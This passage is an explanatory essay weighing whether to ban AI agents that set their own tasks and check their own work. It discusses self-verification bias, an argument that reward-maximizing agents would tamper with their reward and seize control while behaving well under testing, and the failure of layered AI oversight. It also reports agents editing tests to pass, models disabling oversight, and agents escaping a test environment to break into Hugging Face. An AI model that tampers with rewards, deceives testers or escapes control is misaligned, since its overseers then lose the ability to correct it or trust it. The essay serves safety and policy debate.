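# Whether to Prohibit AI Agents That Set Their Own Tasks and Check Their Own Work

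## What it means for AI to prompt and verify itself

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions as it goes and using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Usually, people decide what the agent should do and tell it so (prompting), then judge whether the result is correct and acceptable (verifying). Engineers have begun to hand parts of both jobs to the software. Some people who worry about where this leads propose prohibiting AI that prompts and verifies itself, while continuing to build AI that humans prompt and verify. Others see no need for such a rule, and still others would allow these systems within limits.

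### The exchange

The proposal appears in this plain form in a reader's comment under *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, an essay by Balaji Srinivasan, a technologist and investor. The essay expands a list of eight observations on AI that circulated in June 2025, including in Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on AI*. The list opens with the claim that AI does tasks "middle-to-middle, not end-to-end". People have to say what is wanted and check what comes back, so as AI speeds up the middle, business spending moves to the two ends. The essay adds that current agents "can't set complex goals, or properly verify outputs", which is why Srinivasan prefers to call AI amplified intelligence. His wider argument is that AI is a constrained technology with many competing makers. The essay also links to The a16z Show's podcast interview with him, *Balaji Srinivasan*, released on 28 July 2025.

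He does not claim the constraints are permanent. The June list ends with the caveat that everything could change if "self-prompting, self-verifying, and self-replicating AI in the physical world" gets going, though he sees open research questions before that point. The essay includes a similar concession.

The reader accepts this picture of today's AI and draws a prohibition from it. Laid out as an argument, the comment runs:

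1. Today's AI is not agentic, and humans do the prompting and verifying.
2. For that reason, today's AI is not going to kill everyone.
3. Future AI may be agentic and may do the prompting and verifying for us. (The reader equates this with artificial general intelligence or artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work.)
4. That something has never happened does not show that it is impossible.
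5. AI of this kind could kill everyone, and that possibility outweighs whatever we would gain by building it.
6. Therefore no one should build AI that is agentic and does the prompting and verifying for us.

The conclusion depends on the fifth step, which the comment leaves unstated. The reader also says this is not an argument against progress, because AI will be fabulously productive and humanity will flourish as long as nobody crosses the line. The "something" that has never happened could be AI of this kind or a disaster that such AI causes, and the two readings call for different evidence.

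Both writers think that humans now prompt AI and verify its work, and that this could change. They disagree about how people should respond.

They also share a demanding use of the word "agentic". Srinivasan does not apply it to today's AI because the software is "not truly independent of you". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions from the AI literature, which show that most computer scientists require less. Michael Wooldridge's 1999 definition requires autonomous action in some environment to meet "design objectives", which the designer sets. Shavit and colleagues' 2023 definition requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance, regardless of who picks the goals. Franklin and Graesser's 1997 definition comes closest to Srinivasan's,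 since their agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". A coding tool can easily meet Shavit and colleagues' definition without meeting Srinivasan's, so anyone testing the claim that today's AI "is not agentic" has to choose a definition first. The weaker sense is more useful for describing how the software works.

### One coding task, from prompt to stop

Anthropic makes the Claude models and a coding agent called Claude Code. Its guide *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a developer who types "fix the failing tests". Tests are short programs that run parts of a larger program and compare the results with what its programmers expect, so a failing test usually means that something is broken. The developer prompts the agent by typing the sentence, and verifies its work afterward by reading the changed code and deciding whether to keep it. Between these two steps, the agent runs in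 a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by an OpenAI engineer (Bolin, 2026), describes how this loop works in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent product.

The loop starts when the program surrounding the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a text from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note on which folders it may change, and finally the developer's sentence. The model takes in this text and produces more text, which may include a plan to run the tests, see which ones fail, and look for the cause. Codex has a separate tool for recording and updating such a plan.

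To act, the model requests a tool call, in this case the command that runs the tests, and the harness carries it out. The model observes the result when the harness automatically appends the command's output, here a set of error messages, to the text. The agent then searches for the relevant source files, reads them and edits them, using one or more tool calls for each step. After editing, it checks its work by running the tests again.

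After every tool call, the harness appends the new text to the unchanged old text and feeds all of it back into the model. The developer wrote one line of that text, but after several rounds much of it consists of the model's reasoning, its tool requests and the tools' replies. This accumulated record determines what the model requests next, so the agent is writing its own next instruction. Such agents normally run by prompting themselves in this modest sense, and Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user.

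The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool call. Nothing outside the model has to confirm that the job is done. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for developers, says that an ordinary session stops when Claude judges the task complete or needs more context. A modest kind of self-verification is therefore also present from the start, even where the developer makes the final decision.

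### Who prompts and who verifies

A human or an AI system can do either job, so there are four combinations. The table's examples come from Anthropic's two guides and its documentation of the /goal command, which lets a developer state a condition and leave the agent to work until the condition holds.

| | A human verifies | AI verifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A human prompts** | A developer asks for a "like" button, tries it out and decides whether it will do. | A developer asks for everything in a design document; a second model decides when the work meets all the criteria. |
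| **AI prompts** | The agent studies a project and proposes a plan of changes; the developer accepts or rejects it. | Every hour an automatic routine looks for new bug reports; agents work out fixes and write them, and another agent reviews them. |

The reader's prohibition targets the bottom-right cell, but the examples in the bottom row don't fit the grid as neatly as it suggests. In the planning case, the AI system writes the instructions, but they still serve the developer's purpose. In the bug-report case, a person decided that bug reports were worth acting on, wrote the standing order, and can switch the routine off, but each task comes from whoever filed the report. Whether that person has stopped prompting or has prompted once for many tasks depends on whether prompting means choosing each task or choosing the purpose behind all of them.

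### Sub-tasks and goals

In the coding example, the developer supplied the goal, "fix the failing tests", and the agent came up with the sub-task, "read the error output". An agent that looked over a company's software, decided the tests needed attention, and started working on them without being asked would have chosen the goal as well.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build this distinction into a scale of goal complexity. Their intermediate level covers agents that break a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly. At the next level, there are many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves, and the agent must balance and order them to succeed. Only an agent at the top level, which they call unbounded, can "generate its own goal structures". An agent could therefore move up most of this scale and become far more capable without choosing its own purpose.

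Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also include the ability to interpret underspecified objectives in the top level, which blurs the boundary because nearly every prompt is underspecified to some extent. Anthropic encourages this, advising developers to delegate as they would to a capable colleague and let the agent choose files and commands. An agent told to "fix the failing tests" has to decide how, but one told to "make the website better" must also decide what counts as better, and so supplies a good part of the goal itself. With an instruction as loose as "make the company money", the human would do little more than start the process.

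### Three kinds of checking

"The AI checks its own work" can mean that the model that did the work rates it, that a different model rates it, or that an external checker tests it. These methods differ considerably in reliability. An external checker is a test whose result does not depend on any model's judgement, such as a program's test suite or a formal proof checker, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic.

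Having a model check its own work has a measurable weakness. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches (proposed code changes) for problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from software projects, and then rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests determined which patches worked. They scored the ratings by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a fresh conversation, as if from an unnamed source, 0.92 when the model rated the patch one turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

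The inflation was mostly in the ratings of broken patches, which is a bad way for a checker to err. These were simple trials with one patch at a time, so the exact figures may not carry over to an agent several hours into a job. But they do show that review by "the same model" covers two cases, because a model can be a much better judge of its own code in a new conversation, without the history of having produced it, than when it carries straight on. Anthropic similarly advises developers to use a second agent for code review, because a reviewer with fresh context is less biased.

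The /goal command brings in another model to evaluate the agent's progress. Whenever the working agent finishes a turn, the harness sends the developer's condition and the conversation so far to this smaller, faster model, which returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met, or impossible. The evaluator makes a separate judgement, but it cannot run commands or open files, so its only evidence is the transcript that the working agent's session produced. If the agent never ran the tests, the evaluator cannot run them itself. A verdict of "not yet met" comes with a reason, which the agent takes as guidance for its next turn, so the evaluator also prompts the agent.

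An external checker avoids the problem of biased ratings, and Anthropic's tools let a developer use a script instead of a model to check routine conditions. The essay *Own the Outer Loop* treats this separation as part of sound design, with an independent check determining when the work is done, whatever the model reports. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test. An agent with permission to edit the test files could also turn a failure into a pass by changing the test, so Anthropic's documentation suggests adding a constraint such as "no other test file is modified" to the condition. If the agent wrote the tests, their content still depends on the model's judgment, even though a script runs them.

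Even a perfect test can establish only that the code does what the test requires. Verification also requires somebody to decide whether that is acceptable and to answer for the decision. Researchers whose work MIT Sloan summarises emphasise this second part. They expect firms to differ more in their ability to vouch for what AI produces than in their ability to deploy it, and they regard human capacity for checking as scarce.

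### Matters of degree

An AI agent can set its own goals and check its own work to varying degrees. Anthropic's guide sorts the ways of running its agent by what the person hands over. In an ordinary session, the person hands over the check, as when the agent tests a button in a browser before reporting back. With /goal, the person hands over the decision to stop. With a timer, the person hands over the trigger, and the same instruction runs again every few minutes without anyone typing it. In what the guide calls a proactive loop, such as the hourly bug-report routine, the person hands over the prompt. A single task can also combine different kinds of checking. In one of the guide's examples, the agent is told to raise a web page's score on a measuring tool to 90 and to give up after five tries. The tool computes the score, a model decides whether the condition holds, and a human chose the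 target score and the limit on tries.

An agent's permission to act is separate from whether it prompts or verifies itself. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before every file edit and shell command. In automatic mode, an AI classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. In either mode, the developer can read every changed line afterward or never look at the final result.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy separately from goal complexity. Their six levels, adapted from the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, run from a system that can act only as its principal (the person or group in charge) dictates to one that performs all tasks without oversight or control. The hourly routine ranks fairly high because it runs with nobody present, though its work is narrow and well defined. An agent that plans a difficult migration and then waits for approval has a harder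 goal but less autonomy.

Anthropic advises developers who are new to loops to find a task where they are the bottleneck and ask which piece they could hand off. A team that hands off one piece at a time can end up with software that finds its own tasks and approves its own fixes, perhaps without anyone having decided to build such a system.

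## The case for prohibition

The reader who wanted to prohibit AI that prompts and verifies itself never explained how such AI could kill everyone. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell had already described a mechanism in "Regulating advanced artificial agents", published in *Science* in April 2024. The article concerns what they call long-term planning agents, systems designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. It argues that nobody should build such agents above some level of capability.

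Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also argued for a prohibition in 2025, because they think ordinary errors and attackers do more damage as people give agents more control. That could be true even if Cohen and his co-authors are wrong about how advanced agents would behave.

### Why an agent would guard its reward

The main example of a long-term planning agent is one trained by reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to score higher in future. The *Science* article describes a hypothetical case in which engineers use money as the reward and train an agent to maximise profit on an online retail platform (quoted in the critical blog post *Existential risks from AI*, 2024).

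Cohen explained the reasoning in September 2024 on the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, drawing on an earlier technical paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. His claim is conditional: an agent would probably take control of human infrastructure if it met certain assumptions. Applied to the online shop, they are roughly these:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do. It can work out, for instance, that its reward depends on a sales figure in a database.
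2. It acts rationally when uncertain, so it looks for information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not rule out in advance that it could get high reward by interfering with the process that delivers the reward. Its whole history fits the hypothesis that profit brings reward, but fits equally well the hypothesis that the number in the database does.
4. Experimenting with that process is not extremely costly. The agent can change the number and see what happens.
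5. Some course of action open to the agent would succeed in taking control away from people.

The experiment in the fourth step distinguishes between the two hypotheses. If the agent learns that its reward depends on the number itself, it can get more reward by setting the number than by selling anything. People would correct the number once they noticed, so the agent would have to stop them to keep its reward high. Even after it succeeded, a small chance of interruption would remain, which it could always reduce further with more energy and resources. Cohen expects human extinction as a likely side effect of that effort, which doesn't require the agent to turn against anyone or acquire a new goal.

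A toy calculation with invented numbers shows why the long horizon matters. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 units of reward per step. A takeover attempt earns nothing for 100 steps, then succeeds with probability 0.9 and earns 1 unit per step from then on. If it fails, it earns nothing more. Over T steps, honest work is worth 0.8T and the attempt is worth 0.9(T − 100) on average. The two are equal at 900 steps. At 200 steps, honest work is worth more (160 against 90), and at 10,000 steps, the attempt is worth more (8,910 against 8,000). If the chance of success were below 0.8, honest work would be worth more at any length. So an agent with a fixed objective could behave well while it was weak or short-sighted, and stop once it was neither.

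Cohen has tried to exploit this himself. In his design for a "boxed myopic" agent, the system works with a person in a sealed room and maximises reward only within the current episode. The episode ends before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside the room can affect that reward. He admits that such an agent could not interact quickly with the wider economy, and his interviewer, Jakub Kraus, expected business pressure to favour agents that could.

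The third assumption seems to me the most contestable, and Cohen accepts that it is less plausible for humans. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked, and he does not claim to know what in human development makes them refuse. He also grants that some long-term planning agents might be "not only benign but magnificent", but objects that nobody knows how to build one on purpose.

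### Why passing a test would not be enough

The developer of most dangerous products can build one, test it and withdraw it if it fails. Cohen and his co-authors think this approach does not work for a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a research fellow, argues that testers can learn whether a system would escape human control only by giving it an opportunity to escape, which a capable system might take.

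Testers could give an agent a fake opportunity to misbehave in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment where its actions lack the effects it expects, and shut it down if it took the opportunity. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that this should work on any agent that is fooled. But an agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well, because it must pass to be deployed. Researchers could therefore spend years publishing successful results on agents that don't recognise tests without learning anything about the first agent that does.

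An agent would not need to be especially cunning to deceive its supervisors. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that it could behave harmlessly until a fixed date, or work as intended nearly all the time and misbehave only when its supervisors were not watching. The paper compares this to how people behave in job interviews.

Cohen doesn't expect AI supervisors to solve the problem either. In scalable oversight, a weaker AI system judges a somewhat stronger one, which judges a stronger one still, so that no overseer is far behind the system it oversees. He argues that if all of them maximise reward, the strongest can take control and set every overseer's reward to the maximum, and the overseers only have to do nothing. He doesn't see this problem with systems that imitate people, because a chain of them would amount to an organisation of humans.

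The testing argument depends on the argument about reward. If a system has no long-run objective that deployment would serve, it has no reason to fake good behavior during tests, and a good result is ordinary evidence that it is safe. But if some agents would have such an objective, developers can't rely on testing, the usual method, to find out which ones. Cohen and his co-authors conclude that "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents), and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

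A ban on long-term planning agents has a different target from a ban on agents that set their own tasks and check their own work. A long-term planning agent would still be dangerous if a human typed its first instruction and checked its work every evening, because the danger comes from what the agent maximises and over how long. A routine that finds its own bug reports each hour and approves its own fixes, on the other hand, need not plan for the distant future at all.

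### Whether training produces agents that pursue reward

The main objection is that Cohen and his co-authors misunderstand what reward does. The blog post *Existential risks from AI* notes that reinforcement learning, as psychologists use the term, does not require the learner to value reinforcement. A "reward" could just be an increase in the probability of the response that led to it. An engineer could build a system that valued reward for its own sake, but it would do its job no better, and perhaps worse, because looking for other sources of reward would distract it.

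Alex Turner, an AI researcher, made a similar case in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He wrote that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Rewarding a robot for picking up litter strengthens whatever inside the robot recognises litter, moves towards it and puts it away. Training produces a system that deals with litter, and there's no particular reason for that system to pursue the reward itself.

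People often answer Turner by pointing to reward hacking, where a model scores well in a way its developers did not intend. He replies that nearly all such cases resemble a coding model that passes tests by writing the expected answers into its program. The model has found a bad solution that training happened to reward, which is different from searching for ways to maximize the reward. I think he is right about this difference, and that many examples of reward hacking therefore support Cohen less than they seem to.

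Cohen's partial reply is that reinforcement learning algorithms are meant to make an agent choose actions that maximise reward, and in a complicated world an agent that stays open-minded about where reward comes from should do this better. If so, Turner could be describing weak learners, and stronger ones would come closer to the theoretical maximiser. The writer Gwern, another critic of Turner, holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*. The person asking that question wanted proofs or experiments showing which algorithms.

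A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended task whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so researchers cannot tell them apart by watching them in normal conditions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) describes an experiment that addressed this problem by changing what models believed. The researchers trained models further on synthetic documents about what the grader rewards, chosen so that the grader's preference conflicted with what users or developers wanted. They then measured how often the models adopted each party's preferred behaviour.

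The tendency to side with the grader generally increased during reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, and a version of it trained to reward-hack. The average shift in behaviour towards the grader's preference was 33% in the original and 86% in the reward-hacking version.

This is evidence that an engineer could end up with a reward-seeker without setting out to build one. But the behavior falls well short of that of the agent in Cohen's argument. Giving a grader the answer it scores highly is far less extreme than taking control of the grading system, and the experiment did not show models planning over months or years to protect their reward.

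How far ahead the model optimises would also still matter. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a system optimising the return on a single action might be less likely to attempt a takeover than one optimising reward over a whole episode. Both would behave the same way in typical cases, so they would be equally useful but hard to tell apart.

Cohen told the Center for AI Policy in 2024 that today's language models were technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones". He said their strength came mainly from imitating human text, which worries him much less than reinforcement learning does. Kraus objected that predicting text well might take greater-than-human intelligence. Cohen agreed, but thought a faithful imitator would use the extra intelligence to work out what a person would write, and would then write something no more effective. He conceded that further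 training towards another objective might release the hidden ability. His argument therefore applies more strongly to models that get more of their abilities from reinforcement learning.

### What people give up when they cede control

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, a program only displays the model's output. At the next, the model chooses between two paths that a programmer wrote, and above that it picks which tool to run and with what inputs. A multi-step agent also decides what to do next and whether to continue. At the top is the fully autonomous agent, defined as a system that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Ordinary coding agents already write and run code, so it is mainly the quoted phrase that distinguishes fully autonomous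 agents from them.

To see what changes on the way up, they collected claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies, news reports and research, and grouped them under 14 values. For each value they asked what an agent might add, what could go wrong, and which way the balance moves as people give up control. Six of the fourteen give the flavour:

| Value | Possible benefit | Possible harm | As autonomy rises |
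| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistiveness | An agent helps a blind user on busy staircases | Agents replace employees; users rely on them too much | Benefit and risk both grow |
| Efficiency | Users finish more tasks sooner | People lose time tracing a cascade of errors | Benefit and risk both grow |
| Accuracy | A reliable agent can do more that is useful | One plausible falsehood feeds into many later steps | Risk grows |
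| Privacy | A task can stay confidential, except from the provider | An agent with access to calls and social media reveals intimate details | Risk grows |
| Security | Similar to privacy | Attackers hijack the agent to reach connected systems | Risk grows |
| Safety | Robots defuse bombs or work in hazardous plants | Individually safe steps combine into a harmful one | Risk grows |

Mitchell and colleagues judge that risk increases with autonomy for nine values and that the effect is mixed for five. They find no value for which greater autonomy simply makes people safer. Safety worries them most, partly because it affects several other values. If people trust an unsafe agent with their data, a safety failure quickly becomes a privacy and security failure too.

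The exercise is qualitative and assigns no weights or probabilities, so the count of nine against five is not a score. Some entries are also thinly argued. On humanlikeness, the authors say that even the simplest system carries the benefits and risks, which does little to explain why they mark the risk as growing. I also question their conclusion that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit", because their appendix lists "complete automation of complex processes" as a benefit at that level. Read charitably, they mean that a semi-autonomous agent would deliver most of the benefit anyway.

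If risk increases at every level, why prohibit only the top one? The paper's best answer is in its discussion of security. At the four lower levels, developers control what code the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that creates and runs new code can open a breach no developer foresaw, because it keeps making processes that existing guardrails weren't designed to cover.

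This is also why Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. They judge that these systems have a better balance of risk and benefit, depending on the task and on what the human does. They want reliable ways to override an agent and new methods to verify that it stays within its limits. They say people should also keep some control over artificial general intelligence, if anyone builds it.

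One example used to support keeping humans involved is a false alarm from 1980, when American computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The incident shows the value of verification, but less clearly the value of a human verifier, since much of the benefit came from having a separate source of information to compare.

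Their argument is easier to accept than Cohen's because it doesn't assume an agent that pursues reward or can outwit its testers. But societies ordinarily handle harms like drained bank accounts and leaked messages with liability, insurance and security rules, and showing that these harms increase with autonomy doesn't show that autonomous agents could cause extinction. Someone who wants a ban because everyone might die still needs an argument like Cohen's.

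### AI that develops its own objectives

The proposal closest to the reader's is in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), by Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden. They use a three-level scale that Bernard Zeigler published in 1990. A system at level 1 achieves objectives that people set for it, a system at level 2 also adapts to changes in its environment, and a system at level 3 develops its own objectives. They call a system "fully autonomous" if it is at level 3 and has no responsible human oversight. Under this definition, they could accept an AI that sets its own goals, provided that somebody responsible oversees it.

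Proponents of prohibition give twelve arguments. The most serious is that an AI system might replace the goal people gave it with one that would harm humanity, and they cite experiments in which models changed their goals or tried to disable oversight. Seven more concern misaligned values, including bias inherited from human data, reward hacking and written reasoning that leaves out what influenced the model. The rest cover security, jobs, blind trust and the growing number of AI risks. To protect jobs, they would keep a human overseer even where full automation was possible and profitable, because doing so is humane and gives workers time to learn new skills.

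The quality of the evidence varies. To show that risks are growing, Adewumi and colleagues use an OECD count of AI incidents reported in the media, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then, from February 2023, rose to over 600. The rise began shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, when many more people were using AI and many more journalists were writing about it. The count can't separate the effects of wider use and more coverage from AI becoming more dangerous, and it covers systems well below level 3.

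They also answer six counterarguments, and I found three of these exchanges more useful than the rest:

- **Humans slow things down.** Removing people from the loop could speed up progress, and past industrial revolutions went well where governments paired labour-saving machines with social insurance and bargaining rights. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people makes them redundant and deprives them of a sense of value, and they interpret the "pairing" as a kind of oversight. I don't think it is one. Unemployment insurance helps a displaced worker but doesn't check what a machine does.
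- **Safety measures already work.** OpenAI had over 100 outside experts probe GPT-4o for weaknesses, and Anthropic reported 95% fewer harmful outputs from training a model on explicit principles. Adewumi and colleagues welcome this but say that it does not guarantee safety. That's true, though human oversight does not guarantee it either, so they need to show that oversight catches failures the other measures miss.
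- **AI cannot become fully autonomous.** Some philosophers hold that a rational system would never change its final goal, because doing so would defeat the goal it has. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig disagrees, and Adewumi and colleagues side with him, since they regard reconsidering one's goals as a mark of intelligence.

Even if the philosophers in the last exchange are right, they have ruled out only one route to disaster. The agent in Cohen's argument is dangerous because it keeps the same goal throughout, so a prohibition aimed only at AI that invents new goals would not cover it.

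### How long a ban would last

Adewumi and colleagues consider but reject a time limit on their prohibition, because they think some of their arguments will never expire. For example, they note that bad human attributes have persisted over the generations, so an AI system that learns from people will probably keep inheriting them. Mitchell and colleagues likewise say that humans should "always" keep some control. Cohen and colleagues instead want a ban that governments would relax once researchers could show which long-term planning agents are safe.

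The best-known proposal for a conditional ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition sets a threshold of ability, and the statement does not mention who prompts the system or verifies its work.

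Bengio and Russell signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Bengio. Other signatories include Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The statement has drawn more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The list is good evidence that people with opposing politics share the worry, but much weaker evidence about the danger itself, since most of the famous signatories have no special knowledge of it.

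The institute also commissioned a US poll for the launch. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". Respondents who didn't support the lack of regulation didn't necessarily oppose a race, so I'd rely on the 64%.

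When he signed the statement, Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. I take him to mean that the burden of proof would shift from critics, who today have to establish danger, to developers, who would have to establish safety first. But if Cohen is right that tests can't show that the most capable agents are safe, scientific consensus would have to come from theory that does not yet exist, and Cohen says researchers lack even a roadmap. A conditional ban could therefore last for decades even if nobody intended it to be permanent. The statement also leaves open who would decide that consensus or public support had arrived.

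In March 2026, a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" repeated the two conditions and added a prohibition on systems that replicate themselves or resist being switched off, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Andrea Miotti, who runs the nonprofit ControlAI, argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide but leave other AI development alone.

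### Why proponents think progress would continue

Campaigners for prohibition say they favour AI. They distinguish tools that people direct from systems that act on their own, and they expect most of the good to come from the tools. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed their statement, wants powerful AI that helps to cure diseases "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines", which he considers both unnecessary and dangerous. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* draws the same distinction, describing superintelligent systems as agents that would pursue their own objectives with no human control over their actions.

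Bengio gives a more cautious version. In the comments that Hardin collected, he says that frontier AI could help with major global problems, but that to "safely advance toward superintelligence", we must first work out how to design systems that are incapable of harming people. He is also developing AI without goals of its own as an alternative, and he supports the ban partly to give this research more time.

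Mitchell and colleagues expect people to keep the benefits of semi-autonomous agents. Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate humans and systems trained with too little computing power to threaten anyone. These exemptions could leave much useful AI unrestricted.

None of them shows how much of the benefit depends on the autonomy they would prohibit. If a human can check an AI-designed drug about as quickly as AI can design it, then keeping the human adds little delay. If checking takes much longer, a rule that keeps people in the loop also limits how fast the drugs arrive, which is the bottleneck that opponents of Adewumi and colleagues complain about. Calling the permitted systems "tools" doesn't settle which case is more realistic.

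When Kraus asked him about collateral damage, Cohen acknowledged to the Center for AI Policy that a ban would "absolutely" stop some systems that would have been safe, because nobody can yet define the dangerous ones precisely. Better research could reduce the number of such mistakes, but he did not think governments could safely wait for it.

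## The case that no prohibition is needed

Not all opponents of a ban believe that AI is harmless or will stop improving. Srinivasan, whose essay prompted the reader's proposal, thinks that AI has limits of its own and that its many makers will hold each other in check. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) assume that AI will keep getting more capable, but expect people to control it much as they have controlled other powerful technologies. Their argument is stronger because it would hold even if most of the limits Srinivasan lists disappeared.

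### Four constraints on AI

In *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, Srinivasan sorts the limits on AI into economic, mathematical, practical and physical ones. Some would constrain an agent that set its own tasks, while others only describe the products now on sale.

The economic constraint is that each request to a model costs money and that many models compete. Cost limits how long an agent can run and how many copies can run at once, just as wages limit a company's staff. But companies still hire people who bring in more than they cost. An agent that covered its own costs could run indefinitely, and its owner would have a reason to run more of them. Competition between makers also tends to lower the price of requests, which weakens the limit that cost imposes.

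Srinivasan's mathematical constraint is that AI "provably" can't solve chaotic, turbulent or cryptographic equations. In a chaotic system, a tiny measurement error grows until the forecast is useless. In cryptography, experts assume but have not proved that working out a secret key from public information would take impossibly long. These limits apply to a self-directed agent as much as to a chatbot, but an agent can usually get around them. Srinivasan's example is that AI can't fake a balance on a blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency. But encryption doesn't stop a thief who has the owner's key from spending that balance. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face with the help of stolen credentials, according to Against Moloch's *AI Radar #35*.

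The reader wants to make permanent a practical constraint, that people must prompt AI and verify its work. This constraint doesn't show that a ban is unnecessary, because the ban would apply only to systems that no longer had it. A ban would have very little downside if Srinivasan is right that the constraint will last, since nobody could build the prohibited systems anyway, but if he is wrong, the constraint will no longer prevent them from being built.

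AI agents are physically constrained because they need people to notice what is going on in the world and type it in. Coding agents already get around part of this by reading files and error messages. Srinivasan made a better version of the argument in a December 2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*. He argued that computers can't build and maintain more computers without human help, and that even the Bitcoin network, which has no central operator, needs people to keep it running. To control the physical world, he said, an AI system would have to direct large numbers of people, who are notoriously hard to control, or agile robots, which did not yet exist.

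This would limit a self-directed agent. It also bears on the fifth assumption in Cohen's argument, that some course of action open to the agent would succeed in taking control from people. An agent that got rid of the workers who run the power stations would soon lose its electricity. But people maintain the Bitcoin network voluntarily because it pays, which is also why it would be so hard to shut down, and an agent with money could hire people on the same terms. The host, Nathan Labenz, thought there was a significant chance that within five to ten years AI systems would become independent enough to be the main drivers of world history.

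In that interview, Srinivasan suggested another safeguard, using inputs designed to make a model fail. Researchers at FAR AI, a safety group, had found a simple strategy that beat a superhuman Go program but would have lost easily to a good human player. He conjectured that anyone with access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) could always find such an input and use it to shut the system down. This would be a useful off switch if it worked, but he also guessed that engineers could probably fix the weakness. Until they do, attackers can use it too, perhaps to take over an agent instead of stopping it.

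Srinivasan doesn't claim that these limits are permanent. He mentions one way past them, combining the intuitive, probabilistic thinking of AI models with the exact logic of ordinary software, and calls it an open research problem. A coding agent that tests its own programs already does this in a crude way.

### Rival models and the balance of power

Srinivasan also argues that no single AI system will dominate. Many companies and countries have models of similar ability, small teams can do more with them than before, and good open-source models keep being released. He therefore expects a balance of power between "various human/AI fusions" rather than a single system that turns everybody into paperclips.

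This is a reasonable answer to stories in which one system suddenly outruns all the others. It works less well against ordinary accidents, which a balance of power doesn't prevent even if it deters conquest, and having more makers raises the chance that one of them releases a careless agent. The balance also depends on people staying in charge of each "fusion". If the agents set their own tasks, whether they check each other depends on whether their aims conflict, and agents built in similar ways might find it easier to cooperate.

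Srinivasan also expects conflict. He told Labenz that people would have their own AI gods and that there would be "war of the gods", and he writes in his essay that killer AI already exists in the form of drones and that every country is pursuing them. Someone who worries about extinction could accept all of this and still want a ban.

### Why more capable AI need not be more powerful

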